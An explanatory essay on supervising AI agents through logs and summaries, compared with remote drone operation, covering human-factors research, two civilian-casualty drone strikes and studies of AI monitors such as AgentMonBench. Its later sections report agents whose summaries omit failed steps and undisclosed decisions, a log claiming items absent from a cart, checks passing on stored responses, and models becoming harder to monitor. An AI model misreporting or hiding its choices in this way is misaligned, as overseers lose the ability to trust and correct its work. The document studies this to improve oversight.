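# Supervising AI agents through logs, dashboards and summaries, with evidence from remote drone operation

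## Supervising a drone or an AI agent through a screen

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or files. People use agents for tasks ranging from writing software to ordering a meal. A human supervisor still has to notice when the work goes wrong and correct it, but rarely sees the work itself. The supervisor sees a trace, which records the agent's actions, stated reasons and screenshots, or a summary, which is a shorter account usually written by the agent or another model.

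Remote pilots have long worked in much the same way. They fly or supervise an uncrewed aircraft (a drone) from a control station and know it only through a camera feed and instruments. The safety record is poor. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a chapter by Hobbs from NASA's Ames Research Center, reports that in 2015 accidents destroyed the US Air Force's MQ-9 drones at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, against 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. Uncertified components and a lack of backup systems explain part of the gap, but Hobbs also blames designers who gave too little thought to the pilots. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have spent decades on such problems. Experiments on people who check AI agents are much newer, and most are small.

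### Supervisory control

Both jobs are forms of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while automation carries out the task. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare this to a boss who gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the boss. When a computer replaces the staff, the supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when the automation needs overriding, and learning from the experience. The supervisor monitors and adjusts at very short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning only at long ones.

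Because the supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer", as Sheridan and Hennessy put it, he or she may be unable to tell whether the computer is checking its actions against the world or just working through a list of commands. No one can be aware of every event in a complex system, so their ideal display gives all the information a decision requires and no more, in the most understandable form, and draws attention to conditions such as failures. But a designer has to choose this information before anyone knows what will go wrong.

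Remote pilots became supervisors partly because of the radio link. A command takes about 100 milliseconds to reach a drone through a nearby antenna, and the aircraft's response takes about as long to appear on the pilot's display. Through a satellite, the round trip can take a second or more, and sometimes the link drops out. A drone that needed constant hand corrections would be very hard to fly under these conditions, so nearly all drones have some automation, though the amount varies. In *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, McCarley and Wickens describe drones that a pilot steers with stick and rudder from a camera image, others that a pilot controls by choosing settings from a menu or dial, and others whose autopilot follows preprogrammed coordinates. Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014), in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, report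 that military operators have moved away from the stick and increasingly manage a mission by plotting waypoints on a map.

### The two kinds of screen

NASA's MPATH, a research control station for small drones, is fairly typical of newer stations. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) describes a map that shows the drone, with colored bands around its icon for safe and unsafe directions of travel. A panel on the right gives the vehicle's status. Smaller panels carry messages from the automated systems on board, including one that steers around other aircraft and one that picks a site for an emergency landing. The operator confirms an action by moving a slider. Other stations add a camera feed, an indicator of link strength, a chat window and alarms. The camera may give only a narrow "soda straw" view,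 and Hobbs lists stations in which one alarm tone has several meanings. The operator also lacks many cues that a pilot on board would use, such as the sound of the engine, the smell of a fire and the feel of turbulence.

An agent's review screen has counterparts to many of these. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name. The user first sees a plan, written as a list of steps in ordinary language, and can edit it before work begins. Each step then opens into a list of the agent's actions, which folds away once the step is complete. Beside the list, a live view shows the agent's browser, and screenshots preserve its earlier states. The agent stops to request approval before an irreversible action. The task ends with a final answer, and a side panel marks which of several running tasks need the user's input.

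Someone supervising a drone or an AI agent through a screen can miss a fault for a long time. Every drone needs a procedure to follow if it loses its radio link, and the right procedure depends on where the drone is, so a pilot may have to update it as often as every ten minutes. Hobbs quotes a remote pilot who recalled a flight that began with a valid procedure that nobody later updated. At one point, the drone would have flown into terrain on the way to its next waypoint if the link had failed. The link didn't fail, and the fault was discovered only when the crew handed control to the next operators, who could then replace the procedure with one that fitted the drone's position. Other faults do show up on the instruments, but late. Another pilot didn't know that a throttle had stuck until the display showed the drone 300 feet above the altitude at which it should have leveled off.

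*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked people to have an agent put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant read the log and believed it. They could have taken over the browser and added the missing item, or told the agent to add it, but they never noticed the error.

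The lost-link procedure and the log both looked correct on their own. But the procedure didn't fit the drone's position, and the log didn't match the cart. To find either fault, somebody had to think of comparing the two.

### Watching live, approving actions and reviewing finished work

A supervisor who watches live can stop the work at any moment. Under an approval scheme, the system halts before certain actions until the supervisor accepts or rejects them. A supervisor who reviews finished work starts after the agent has stopped, when some errors can no longer be repaired. Remote pilots mostly watch live because a later review can't undo a crash. For agents, the choice depends more on the task, since a bad draft does much less harm than a deleted production database.

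Developers mix these methods. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents and found live monitoring and later review, but also setting limits before the agent starts and planning the task with it. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is. Among the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 26.2% reported watching which files the agent reads. One usually let the agent run and checked the output at the end, and another said that following an agent too closely turns its user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

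Even approving a single action is hard to do well, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), because the approver has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and what the next action might set off. Many people stop trying. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of the company's coding agent, which used to ask before it ran commands or modified files, developed "approval fatigue" and began approving actions without paying close attention.

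That default has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 an automated check, rather than the user, would screen each action in new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. The agent returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The announcement also reports that users rejected 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the agent's plans. People may read plans more carefully, or they may just find more to disagree with in a plan than in a routine command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which draws on the company's usage data, adds that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. These users now supervise less by approving single actions and more by reviewing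 plans, interrupting the agent and checking finished work.

### Awareness, workload and vigilance

Three concepts from research on pilots describe the supervisor's mental state. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire people fill in after the task. Vigilance is sustained attention to rare signals, and the vigilance decrement is the tendency for people to detect fewer of these signals the longer they monitor.

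Sibley and colleagues give an example in which all of them matter. A tired drone operator has not scanned the display panels for nine minutes, and a chat message about a high-priority target nearby is unread among several others. The operator has made no wrong input, and a record of response times and errors would be blank for those nine minutes. Sibley and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure the operator's state as well as performance.

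### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers count a hit when a supervisor catches a real fault, a miss when the supervisor fails to catch one, and a false alarm when the supervisor reports a fault that isn't there. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, 20 of them with a fault, and three supervisors check all 100.

| Supervisor | Hits (of 20 faulty tasks) | False alarms (of 80 sound tasks) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity, d′ |
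|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Ben | 16 | 20 | 80% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Carla | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |

Ben catches more faults than Ana, but he isn't any better at telling faulty work from sound work. He is readier to report. Carla really is better, since she catches as many faults as Ben with no more false alarms than Ana. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgments, keeps the two qualities apart. It measures the ability to tell faults from normal work, or sensitivity, as

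d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For Ana this gives 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and for Ben 0.84 − (−0.67), which is also about 1.5. (The formula assumes that sound and faulty work produce impressions with the same bell-shaped spread.) A second number captures the readiness to report, which researchers call the criterion or response bias.

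A red banner that urges people to be careful might only make Ana report faults more readily, with more false alarms, as Ben does. A screen that puts the log and the cart side by side might help her tell faulty tasks from correct ones as well as Carla does. Either change could increase hits, so an experiment that counts only hits cannot distinguish them. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. Ana judges 84 tasks correctly and Ben 76, though Ben catches more faults, and a supervisor who never reported anything would score 80.

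Approval rates are limited as evidence for the same reason. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Users might not be paying attention, or the rate might be about right if nearly all the requests are harmless, as the company thinks most of them are. To tell which, one has to know how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

Faults are usually rarer than one in five, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If 10 tasks in 1,000 are faulty and Ana keeps the same rates, she catches 6 faults and raises 99 false alarms. McCarley and Wickens expected automatic systems that warn remote pilots of other aircraft to give many false alerts too, because conflicts are rare and missing one has very serious consequences, which gives designers reason to make the systems sensitive.

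### Detection, speed, confidence and preference

Studies of displays report at least four outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Detection is the share of real faults that people catch, considered together with their false alarms. Speed is how long they take, confidence is how sure they feel, and preference is which display they like or rate as usable. Detection matters most in judging a display meant for supervision, because saving time is useful only if people still catch the faults.

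Confidence is a poor sign that a supervisor has caught an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, a fault that no failed test or error message reveals. Participants missed the defect and rated their confidence in 43 tasks. In 34 of these (79%), they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the figures do not prove that slower checking catches more defects, but they do make a fast review look less reassuring.

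In a small experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, error detection, speed and confidence did not change together. Twelve people judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of them on an ordinary trace display and half on a redesigned one. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the redesign. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the accuracy gain came entirely from a drop in false alarms from two to none. People who caught an error did so faster with the redesign, in 230 seconds on average rather than 271. Those who missed one were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale rather than 3.6. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain.

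Preference is the easiest outcome to collect. Politowicz and colleagues received 13 completed questionnaires after flights with the MPATH station. Ratings were high for usability and interface quality and slightly lower for the quality of information. Such ratings help a designer find irritations, but they don't measure whether an operator would notice a fault. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants compared three experimental summaries with the agent's full trace. On average they liked the full trace least, even though they ranked it best for checking the agent's answer.

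## Errors that come from what the display leaves out or distorts

A mediated error is a mistake that a supervisor makes because the display omits or distorts information or is easy to misread. Even a rested, attentive and skilled supervisor can misjudge a drone or an agent in this way.

In an omission, the information never reaches the screen. A remote pilot can't hear an engine running roughly if no microphone picks up the sound, and a user can't question an assumption that an agent never mentioned. In a distortion, the information shown is wrong. A drone's position on the map may be out of date, or an agent's log may list an item that isn't in the shopping cart. In a misreading, the screen is right but the viewer draws the wrong conclusion. A camera may accurately show a man loading a heavy container into a car, and an analyst who expects a bomb may mistake the container for one.

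The remedy depends on the kind of error. A sharper camera may reveal an object that was too small to see, but it won't help an analyst who sees a container clearly and thinks it is a bomb. One kind of error can also cause another. When a picture is too coarse to show what an object is, viewers rely on what they expect to see. And when one person watches the video and describes it to another, the watcher's misreading distorts what the listener is told, and the listener may have no picture to check it against.

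### What a camera feed leaves out

A drone's radio link can carry a limited amount of data per second, and a wider view, a sharper picture and more frequent updates each use more of it. Designers who want more of one usually have to accept less of another. McCarley and Wickens describe what the operator loses in each case.

A narrow field of view cuts off the edges of the scene, where the ground streaming past helps a pilot judge the aircraft's own motion at low altitude. It also forces the operator to turn the camera to look for other aircraft, missing whatever is outside the frame at the time. Low resolution hides objects that take up little of the picture, so the operator may not spot a distant aircraft until it is much closer, with less time left to turn. A low update rate breaks smooth motion into jumps, which makes the operator less likely to notice a moving aircraft.

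Delay distorts the display because the picture shows an earlier moment. If the picture is half a second old, a car traveling at 40 miles per hour is about 30 feet ahead of where it appears to be. An operator who turns the camera and sees nothing happen may turn it further, then find that it has swung too far. Many operators respond with what McCarley and Wickens call a "go-and-wait strategy", in which they make a small correction, then pause until the picture shows the result.

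Software can make up for some of this. In a 1999 experiment that McCarley and Wickens describe, Van Erp and Van Breda laid a computer-drawn grid over the video from a simulated drone camera. The grid shifted as soon as the operator moved the controls, so it showed how far the camera had moved before the delayed picture did. Although the grid contained no information about the target, when the picture updated slowly, people tracked targets significantly better with the grid than without it.

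Such an overlay can't replace information that the drone never collected. *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, a report for the US Army by Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), points out that a remote pilot doesn't feel the aircraft vibrate or tilt. When ice forms on the wings, for example, a pilot on board who is flying by hand may feel the aircraft respond differently to the controls. A remote pilot using an autopilot may notice nothing, because the autopilot corrects for the ice until it no longer can.

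Missing sound or vibration is harder to notice than a bad picture. A viewer can see that an image is blurred or frozen and knows to be careful, but a control station that doesn't relay engine sound is silent whether the engine is healthy or failing.

### Matching the map, the aircraft and the camera

Even when every display is correct, the operator has to work out how they fit together. Suppose a drone is flying south with its camera pointed east. A target just east of the drone is to the right on a map with north at the top, to the left in a view from the cockpit, and straight ahead in the camera's picture. An operator who forgets to convert between these views will search the wrong place.

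For a doctoral dissertation at MIT, Rabe tested four changes to the displays intended to reduce this effort. One added an orientation aid, such as an arrow pointing north on the video. Another aligned the displays, so that the same direction on the ground pointed the same way on each. The other two combined displays or removed duplicated ones. *Understanding the Effect of Cognitive Reference Frames on Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (Rabe and Hansman, 2016) reports four simulator experiments with a total of 80 subjects, who had to find targets, work out which way an image was facing, track targets and keep the drone on its flight path.

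Alignment helped in all four experiments. People worked out directions faster and found targets sooner, and other measures of performance and workload also improved. The north arrow, which was already accepted practice, helped much less. It made a significant difference when people only had to work out which way an image was facing, but not when they had to find a target. A likely reason is that the arrow only shows how far the picture is turned, so the operator still has to correct for it, while alignment turns the picture for them.

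The subjects knew what they were looking for, so the experiments are better evidence about speed and effort than about noticing an unexpected fault. They do suggest that designers of such screens should let software do the matching wherever it can. An agent's supervisor has to do similar matching when a written plan, a list of actions and a screenshot describe the same step in different forms.

### What mishap reviews blame

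It is hard to tell from accident records how often the display is at fault. McCarley and Wickens cite a 2004 review by Williams of drone accidents that involved human factors. Errors at takeoff and landing made up 67% of these accidents for the Hunter, a military drone, and 78% for the Pioneer, another drone. Both shares were higher than for other types. On these two drones, a pilot at the airfield handles takeoff and landing by watching the aircraft directly and moving a joystick. Pushing the stick to the right sends the drone to the pilot's right when it is flying away, but to the pilot's left when it is coming back. McCarley and Wickens write that this reversal appears to have contributed to a high number of mishaps.

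These pilots' accidents show how easily a fault in the equipment can look like a fault in the person, although they were not mediated errors in the strict sense because the pilots weren't looking at a screen. When a pilot pushed the stick the wrong way, one investigator could reasonably record pilot error, and another could just as reasonably blame whoever designed the control.

Inattention is also hard to attribute to either the crew or the display. In 2014, Whitlock published an investigation into more than 400 mishaps and accidents involving US military drones since 2001. According to Kelley and colleagues, Whitlock emphasized inattention as one of the top contributors and also cited the pilots' lack of sensory input. Pilots can lose attention over a long, quiet shift whatever the display looks like, or because the display gives them nothing to react to, and a count of causes doesn't separate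 the two. Such reviews are good evidence that crews and interfaces both contribute to accidents, but they can't establish what share of accidents a better display would have prevented.

Two airstrikes that killed civilians allow a closer look, because investigators reconstructed what people saw, what they concluded and what they told each other.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

On February 21, 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were searching a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, when an aircraft spotted three vehicles a few miles to the north. A Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada followed the vehicles for almost four hours before two helicopters destroyed all three. Village elders counted 23 dead, while US military investigators identified 15 or 16.

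The military's investigation file includes a 76-page transcript of what the drone crew said as events unfolded. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), a report for the campaign group Article 36, uses it to follow the crew's reasoning. The transcript is valuable because it is the only public record of its kind for an armed drone, but for the same reason nobody can say how typical it is.

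The video showed people getting in and out of the vehicles, a scuffle, and a stop for prayer. The crew believed it also showed three rifles, and image analysts watching the same feed in Florida agreed, but the passengers turned out to have no weapons. The analysts correctly reported children near the vehicles. The crew disputed this more than once, and after some negotiation the description changed to "adolescents". The soldier on the ground who coordinated the aircraft said, "Twelve to thirteen years old with a weapon is just as dangerous."

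Some of the passengers may never have appeared on screen. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* quotes a conversation that apparently followed this strike, in which someone suggests that the women and children never got out at the stops. Someone else recalls that everybody seemed to be wearing black, and that the crew saw colored clothing only afterwards.

The crew inferred much more than the picture showed. When the vehicles turned west, away from the village, the crew described this as "flanking", a maneuver to attack from the side. They reported the scuffle as a possible use of human shields. When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot said, "This is definitely it, this is their force." The passengers were Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, on their way to Kandahar. They were traveling together and in the dark because they feared the Taliban. By the time of the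 strike, they had been driving west for almost three hours and were 21 kilometers from the village they were supposedly about to attack.

The ground commander, who authorized the strike, depended on what others reported by radio, so the crew's words served as the commander's display. The soldier who coordinated the aircraft worked beside the commander and took part in the long discussion in which three parties negotiated a change to the analysts' reading of the picture, from "children" to "adolescents".

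U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) mostly blames reporting and analysis, and doesn't list the camera among the deficiencies. The drone crew reported inaccurately and "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were anything other than an attacking force. Command posts failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not a threat, and the commander did not clearly understand who was in them or where they were going. Two of the remedies were training based on past cases and standard terminology for stressful operations. The US Air Force (2010) similarly described the findings as problems with communication, experience and decision-making. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), four senior officers, including brigade and battalion commanders, received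 formal reprimands, which usually end a career.

Holder gives a different explanation. To justify a strike, the military had to identify weapons, men of fighting age and hostile intent, so the crew looked for those things and found them. Nobody set out to test whether the passengers might be civilians. On this view, the crew's conduct was fairly normal, and more careful reporting alone would not have fixed the problem. One transcript isn't enough to establish how normal the conduct was. But Holder's account explains why nearly all the mistakes made the vehicles look more threatening, which the official list does not. If the only problem had been a poor picture, at least some errors should have made the vehicles look more innocent than they were.

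Two groups of viewers, one in Nevada and one in Florida, wrongly confirmed the sighting of rifles. A second opinion is weaker evidence when both viewers see the same picture and are answering the same question.

### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard. It killed three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group.

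This time there were plenty of cameras. In a briefing transcript that U.S. Central Command (2021) published, General McKenzie said that as many as six MQ-9 drones had been watching a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. Intelligence had also warned of an attack involving a white Corolla. When one arrived at the compound that morning, the drones followed it for eight hours.

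Much of what they recorded was accurate, but people misinterpreted it, as the released pages of Central Command's investigation show. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), a New York Times article based on 66 of those pages, quotes analysts who took a package for explosives because of its "careful handling and size". The table compares several such interpretations with the explanations that emerged later, from Khan, McKenzie's briefing and an earlier Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted.

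| On the video | What analysts or officers concluded | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Men load the trunk at a compound in the afternoon | The items are explosives | Probably water canisters, which Ahmadi was taking home |
| The car makes many stops around the city | The driver is trying to avoid surveillance | Ahmadi was driving colleagues and running errands |
| Someone shuts a courtyard gate behind the car | The courtyard is a staging point and the person is part of the plot | Ahmadi had arrived at the family home |
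| A large fireball follows the missile | The car contained a bomb | Most likely gas from a propane tank behind the car |

None of these conclusions was absurd on its own, but they all depended on the belief that this was the right car, and people then treated them as further evidence for that belief. Another five hours of watching would probably have produced more conclusions with the same flaw.

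The video contained faint signs of children. The team that carried out the strike reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. After reports of civilian deaths, the team went back over its footage and found what McKenzie called "a few partially obscured forms" moving in the compound. Lieutenant General Said, the Air Force inspector general, led a second investigation and found a child on the video two minutes before the launch. In Stars and Stripes (2021), Said called the child "100% not obvious" and added that "you have to be like, no kidding looking for it". By then, Said knew that children had died. The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians* reports that the footage is hard to make out at times and that the color version shows slightly more detail than the other.

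Other information never reached the people who needed it. Commanders did not know that one of the compounds on the car's route was an aid organization's headquarters. The Times confirmed that a CIA drone had been following the car and had observed children just before impact, possibly too late for anyone to act. The released pages mention this drone but not what it observed.

Information also moved slowly after the strike. Khan reports that within minutes analysts raised the possibility of civilian deaths, and that within three hours, after a frame-by-frame review, they concluded that the missile had killed three children. An officer told the two top commanders in Afghanistan. Yet in its first statement that day, Central Command reported "no indications" of civilian casualties, and three days later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous".

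The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of Said's classified report, blames "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Said thought the intelligence itself was probably sound. According to Janes, he told reporters that its "correlation" with a specific house and car had likely broken down. Khan's reporting fits this explanation. The day after the strike, militants fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 meters from the compound where the surveillance had begun, and Times journalists identified their car as a white Toyota.

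Said's recommendations therefore focus more on people than on cameras. He called for procedures against confirmation bias, wider sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. He wanted people outside the immediate team to be able to ask "what else could it be?" Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that these findings are too narrow. Said had warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from a "very unique" one, but the article argues that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone program. Because the full report is classified, outsiders can't check how much weight each cause deserves.

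Poor image quality only partly explains the errors in these two cases. The footage was too poor to rule out a threat or to make the children obvious. But some viewers of the Uruzgan footage did report children, and investigators found a child in the Kabul footage once they looked for one.

### What agents leave out of their reports

A person who returns to an agent's finished task usually reads a summary first. Even if every sentence in it is true, the summary may mislead by omitting an assumption, a failed step or a departure from the instructions.

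Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two AI models on a set of questions. The instructions don't cover unanswered questions, so the agent counts them as wrong, though the second model would have won under another rule. Or the instructions ask for answers that match the reference text exactly, and the agent accepts answers with similar meanings instead. In either case, a report that "the first model scored higher" is true, so the researcher has no reason to doubt it and no way of knowing that the agent made a decision that needed checking.

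Failed steps can disappear from an agent's report without any decision to hide them. An agent working for hours produces more text than its model can process at once, so software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, a process called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of the GPT-6 Astra model that each compaction "can leave out details about why a fix failed". An agent that has lost these details can't include them in its final report. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now lets Astra keep notes from one stretch of work to the next, which should reduce the problem.

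*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of whether AI monitors can find such hidden decisions. The monitors are language models that examine an agent's work and point out the choices the user ought to check. The test has three sets of 100 examples, all drawn from software work.

In the first set, SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents that described the tasks and left the finished software unchanged. The monitor has to find behavior in the software that the shortened document no longer explains, which resembles an assumption a user would want to know about. In SilentSwap, the document stays complete, but each piece of software contains five changes that contradict it. The researchers confirmed that the existing tests passed both before and after each change, so a user who relied on those tests would see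 nothing wrong. FeedbackTrace uses real conversations in which a programmer objected to something a coding agent had done, such as a cleanup step that risked deleting saved data. The monitor is given only what came before the objection and has to predict which decision the user should have checked.

Eight models acted as monitors, first working from the original material and then with an "evidence graph", a method devised by Sun and colleagues. Software builds the graph without using an AI model. It groups pieces of the record that belong to the same activity, links related activities, and keeps a pointer from each piece to its source. For a code repository, one entry might join a condition, the operation it triggers and the result. For a conversation, an entry might join the user's request, the agent's actions and the agent's reply. The monitor reads the graph and makes the judgment itself.

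| Set | What the monitor had to identify | Scores with the original material | Scores with the evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | The missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | What each change did | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | The decision that the user later objected to | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

All scores run from 0 to 1, and each range goes from the weakest model to the strongest. The SpecGAP score penalizes a monitor both for requirements it misses and for those it reports wrongly. In each set, seven of the eight models scored higher with the graph, and the other scored the same or slightly lower.

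Even the best monitors were far from perfect, although they had the underlying record, not just a summary. Length was part of the difficulty. On average, three of the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest FeedbackTrace conversations but only 42% of the longest. The graph raised the second figure by about 11 percentage points. So if a display showed everything, some of the information it now omits would still be hard to find.

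Finding the altered code also didn't guarantee understanding it. On SilentSwap, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash located the altered lines better with the graph (0.49) than with a rival method of organizing code (0.34), but it explained what the changes did slightly worse (0.16 with the graph, 0.18 with the rival method). Similarly, in the Kabul case, analysts saw the men loading the car but misjudged what they were loading.

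AgentMonBench tests AI monitors, so it doesn't measure how well people would do with the same material. Two other AI models graded the explanations. It also doesn't measure how often agents leave things out, because the researchers planted the problems in two of the sets and selected conversations with an objection for the third. It does show that a serious decision can stay hidden even when the test passes and the log is complete, and that even a strong model has difficulty finding it.

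Sun and colleagues also tried the method inside Codex, on five research tasks adapted from problems in real projects. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service passed only because they reused a stored response instead of sending a live request. In another, validation data had leaked into a model's training and produced an apparent improvement. In a third, the agent switched to a slower method after a failure, and this changed how it randomized each problem. Codex by itself mentioned none of the five problems to the user. When the researchers added a review procedure that made Codex look for undisclosed choices and check its claims against the evidence, it disclosed all five.

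Five chosen cases can't show how often the procedure would work, or whether a simple instruction to disclose such things would have worked as well. An agent can also follow every instruction and still leave a failed step out of its report.

A supervisor who reads an agent's stated reasons may still not learn what was left out. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

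### When the system writes its own report

The main difference between the two kinds of supervision is that an AI agent often reports on its own performance, while a drone's camera only supplies pictures. Those pictures may be blurred, late or of the wrong place, but people interpret them, as they did in Uruzgan and Kabul.

An agent's summary combines evidence and interpretation, and both come from the agent whose work is being checked. A single misunderstanding can therefore make both the work and the report wrong. An agent that mistakes a stored response for a live one will think it has tested the connection and report that the connection works, without intending to deceive anyone. The closest drone equivalent is the ground commander in Uruzgan, who relied on descriptions from a crew that had already made up its mind.

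For this reason, a supervisor needs some evidence besides the agent's own account, such as the changed files, records of the requests actually sent, or the state of the shopping cart. This evidence also has limits, as the passing tests in SilentSwap show.

A user can ask an agent what it left out, which isn't possible with a camera. In the five Codex tasks, a procedure that required the agent to look for undisclosed choices revealed problems that its ordinary reports had omitted. The answers were still the agent's own account, but the user could see from them where to look.

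## Situation awareness and why supervisors feel better informed than they are

A supervisor with a complete and accurate display may still not know what is going on. Researchers usually describe this problem with the model from Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), which divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Endsley treated attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness, because people can take in and remember only part of what a busy screen shows.

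### Perception, comprehension and projection

Suppose a drone is inspecting a power line, and an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database.

| Level | The drone's pilot | The agent's supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads that the battery is at 55% and that a strong wind is blowing from behind | Sees in the trace that the agent skipped 212 records |
| Comprehension | Realizes that the wind has been helping, so the flight home will use more power than the flight out | Realizes that these customers have no email address and that the new database requires one |
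| Projection | Expects the battery to run out before the drone gets home unless it turns back now | Expects the agent's next step, deleting the old database, to destroy the only copy of those records |

The wind reading may need to be displayed more prominently if a pilot never looks at it. A pilot who reads it but doesn't connect it with the battery would gain more from a display that calculates the remaining range. The agent's supervisor may understand why the agent skipped 212 records and still lose those records, because the plan for the next step is elsewhere on the screen.

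### How researchers measure awareness

The best-tested method of measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which a researcher stops a simulator at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks questions. A drone pilot might have to say how much charge is left, whether the wind is helping and whether the drone can get home. The researcher compares the answers with those of experts who know the full situation.

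The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) uses timed queries to measure awareness without freezing the task. The researcher asks one question at a time, leaving the displays visible, and records how quickly and accurately the operator answers. An operator who knows where to look should answer sooner. Self-rating is simpler still, since operators just fill in a questionnaire after the session about how aware they were.

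*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) synthesizes 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies and recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. Across 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, SAGAT detected the difference 85.5% of the time. SPAM detected expected differences 64% of the time. Both figures come from an analysis by Endsley, who developed SAGAT, and they will be too high if researchers tended not to publish studies that found no difference. SAGAT requires pausing the task, which is impossible in a real flight but easy with an agent, so it should suit research on agents.

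Self-ratings are much weaker evidence. Most studies found no significant correlation between the most common self-rating questionnaire and scores from freezes or timed queries. A pilot who never saw the wind reading doesn't know anything is missing, and will honestly report a clear picture. Self-ratings also tend to rise with confidence and success at the task. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people who rated their awareness higher were more confident in their answers to questions about the situation but got fewer of them right.

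Measured awareness predicts performance, but far from perfectly. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Endsley's analysis of 243 studies. Awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies with objective measures, with an average correlation of 0.46, which means it accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate association.

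Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) questioned how well awareness captures the mental processes behind performance. Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash's team ignored which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. For instance, knowing where a drone is shouldn't help a pilot reply faster to a chat message. But a well-informed supervisor can perform badly even by Endsley's figures.

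### The charge of circular explanation

Some critics think the concept of situation awareness explains nothing. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats the psychologist John Flach's warning that such explanations are circular. An investigator blames an operator's loss of awareness on complacency, then cites the loss of awareness as proof of the complacency. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, an editorial that introduced a debate on the subject, describe the same problem when people attribute an error to lost awareness and then use the error as evidence that awareness was lost.

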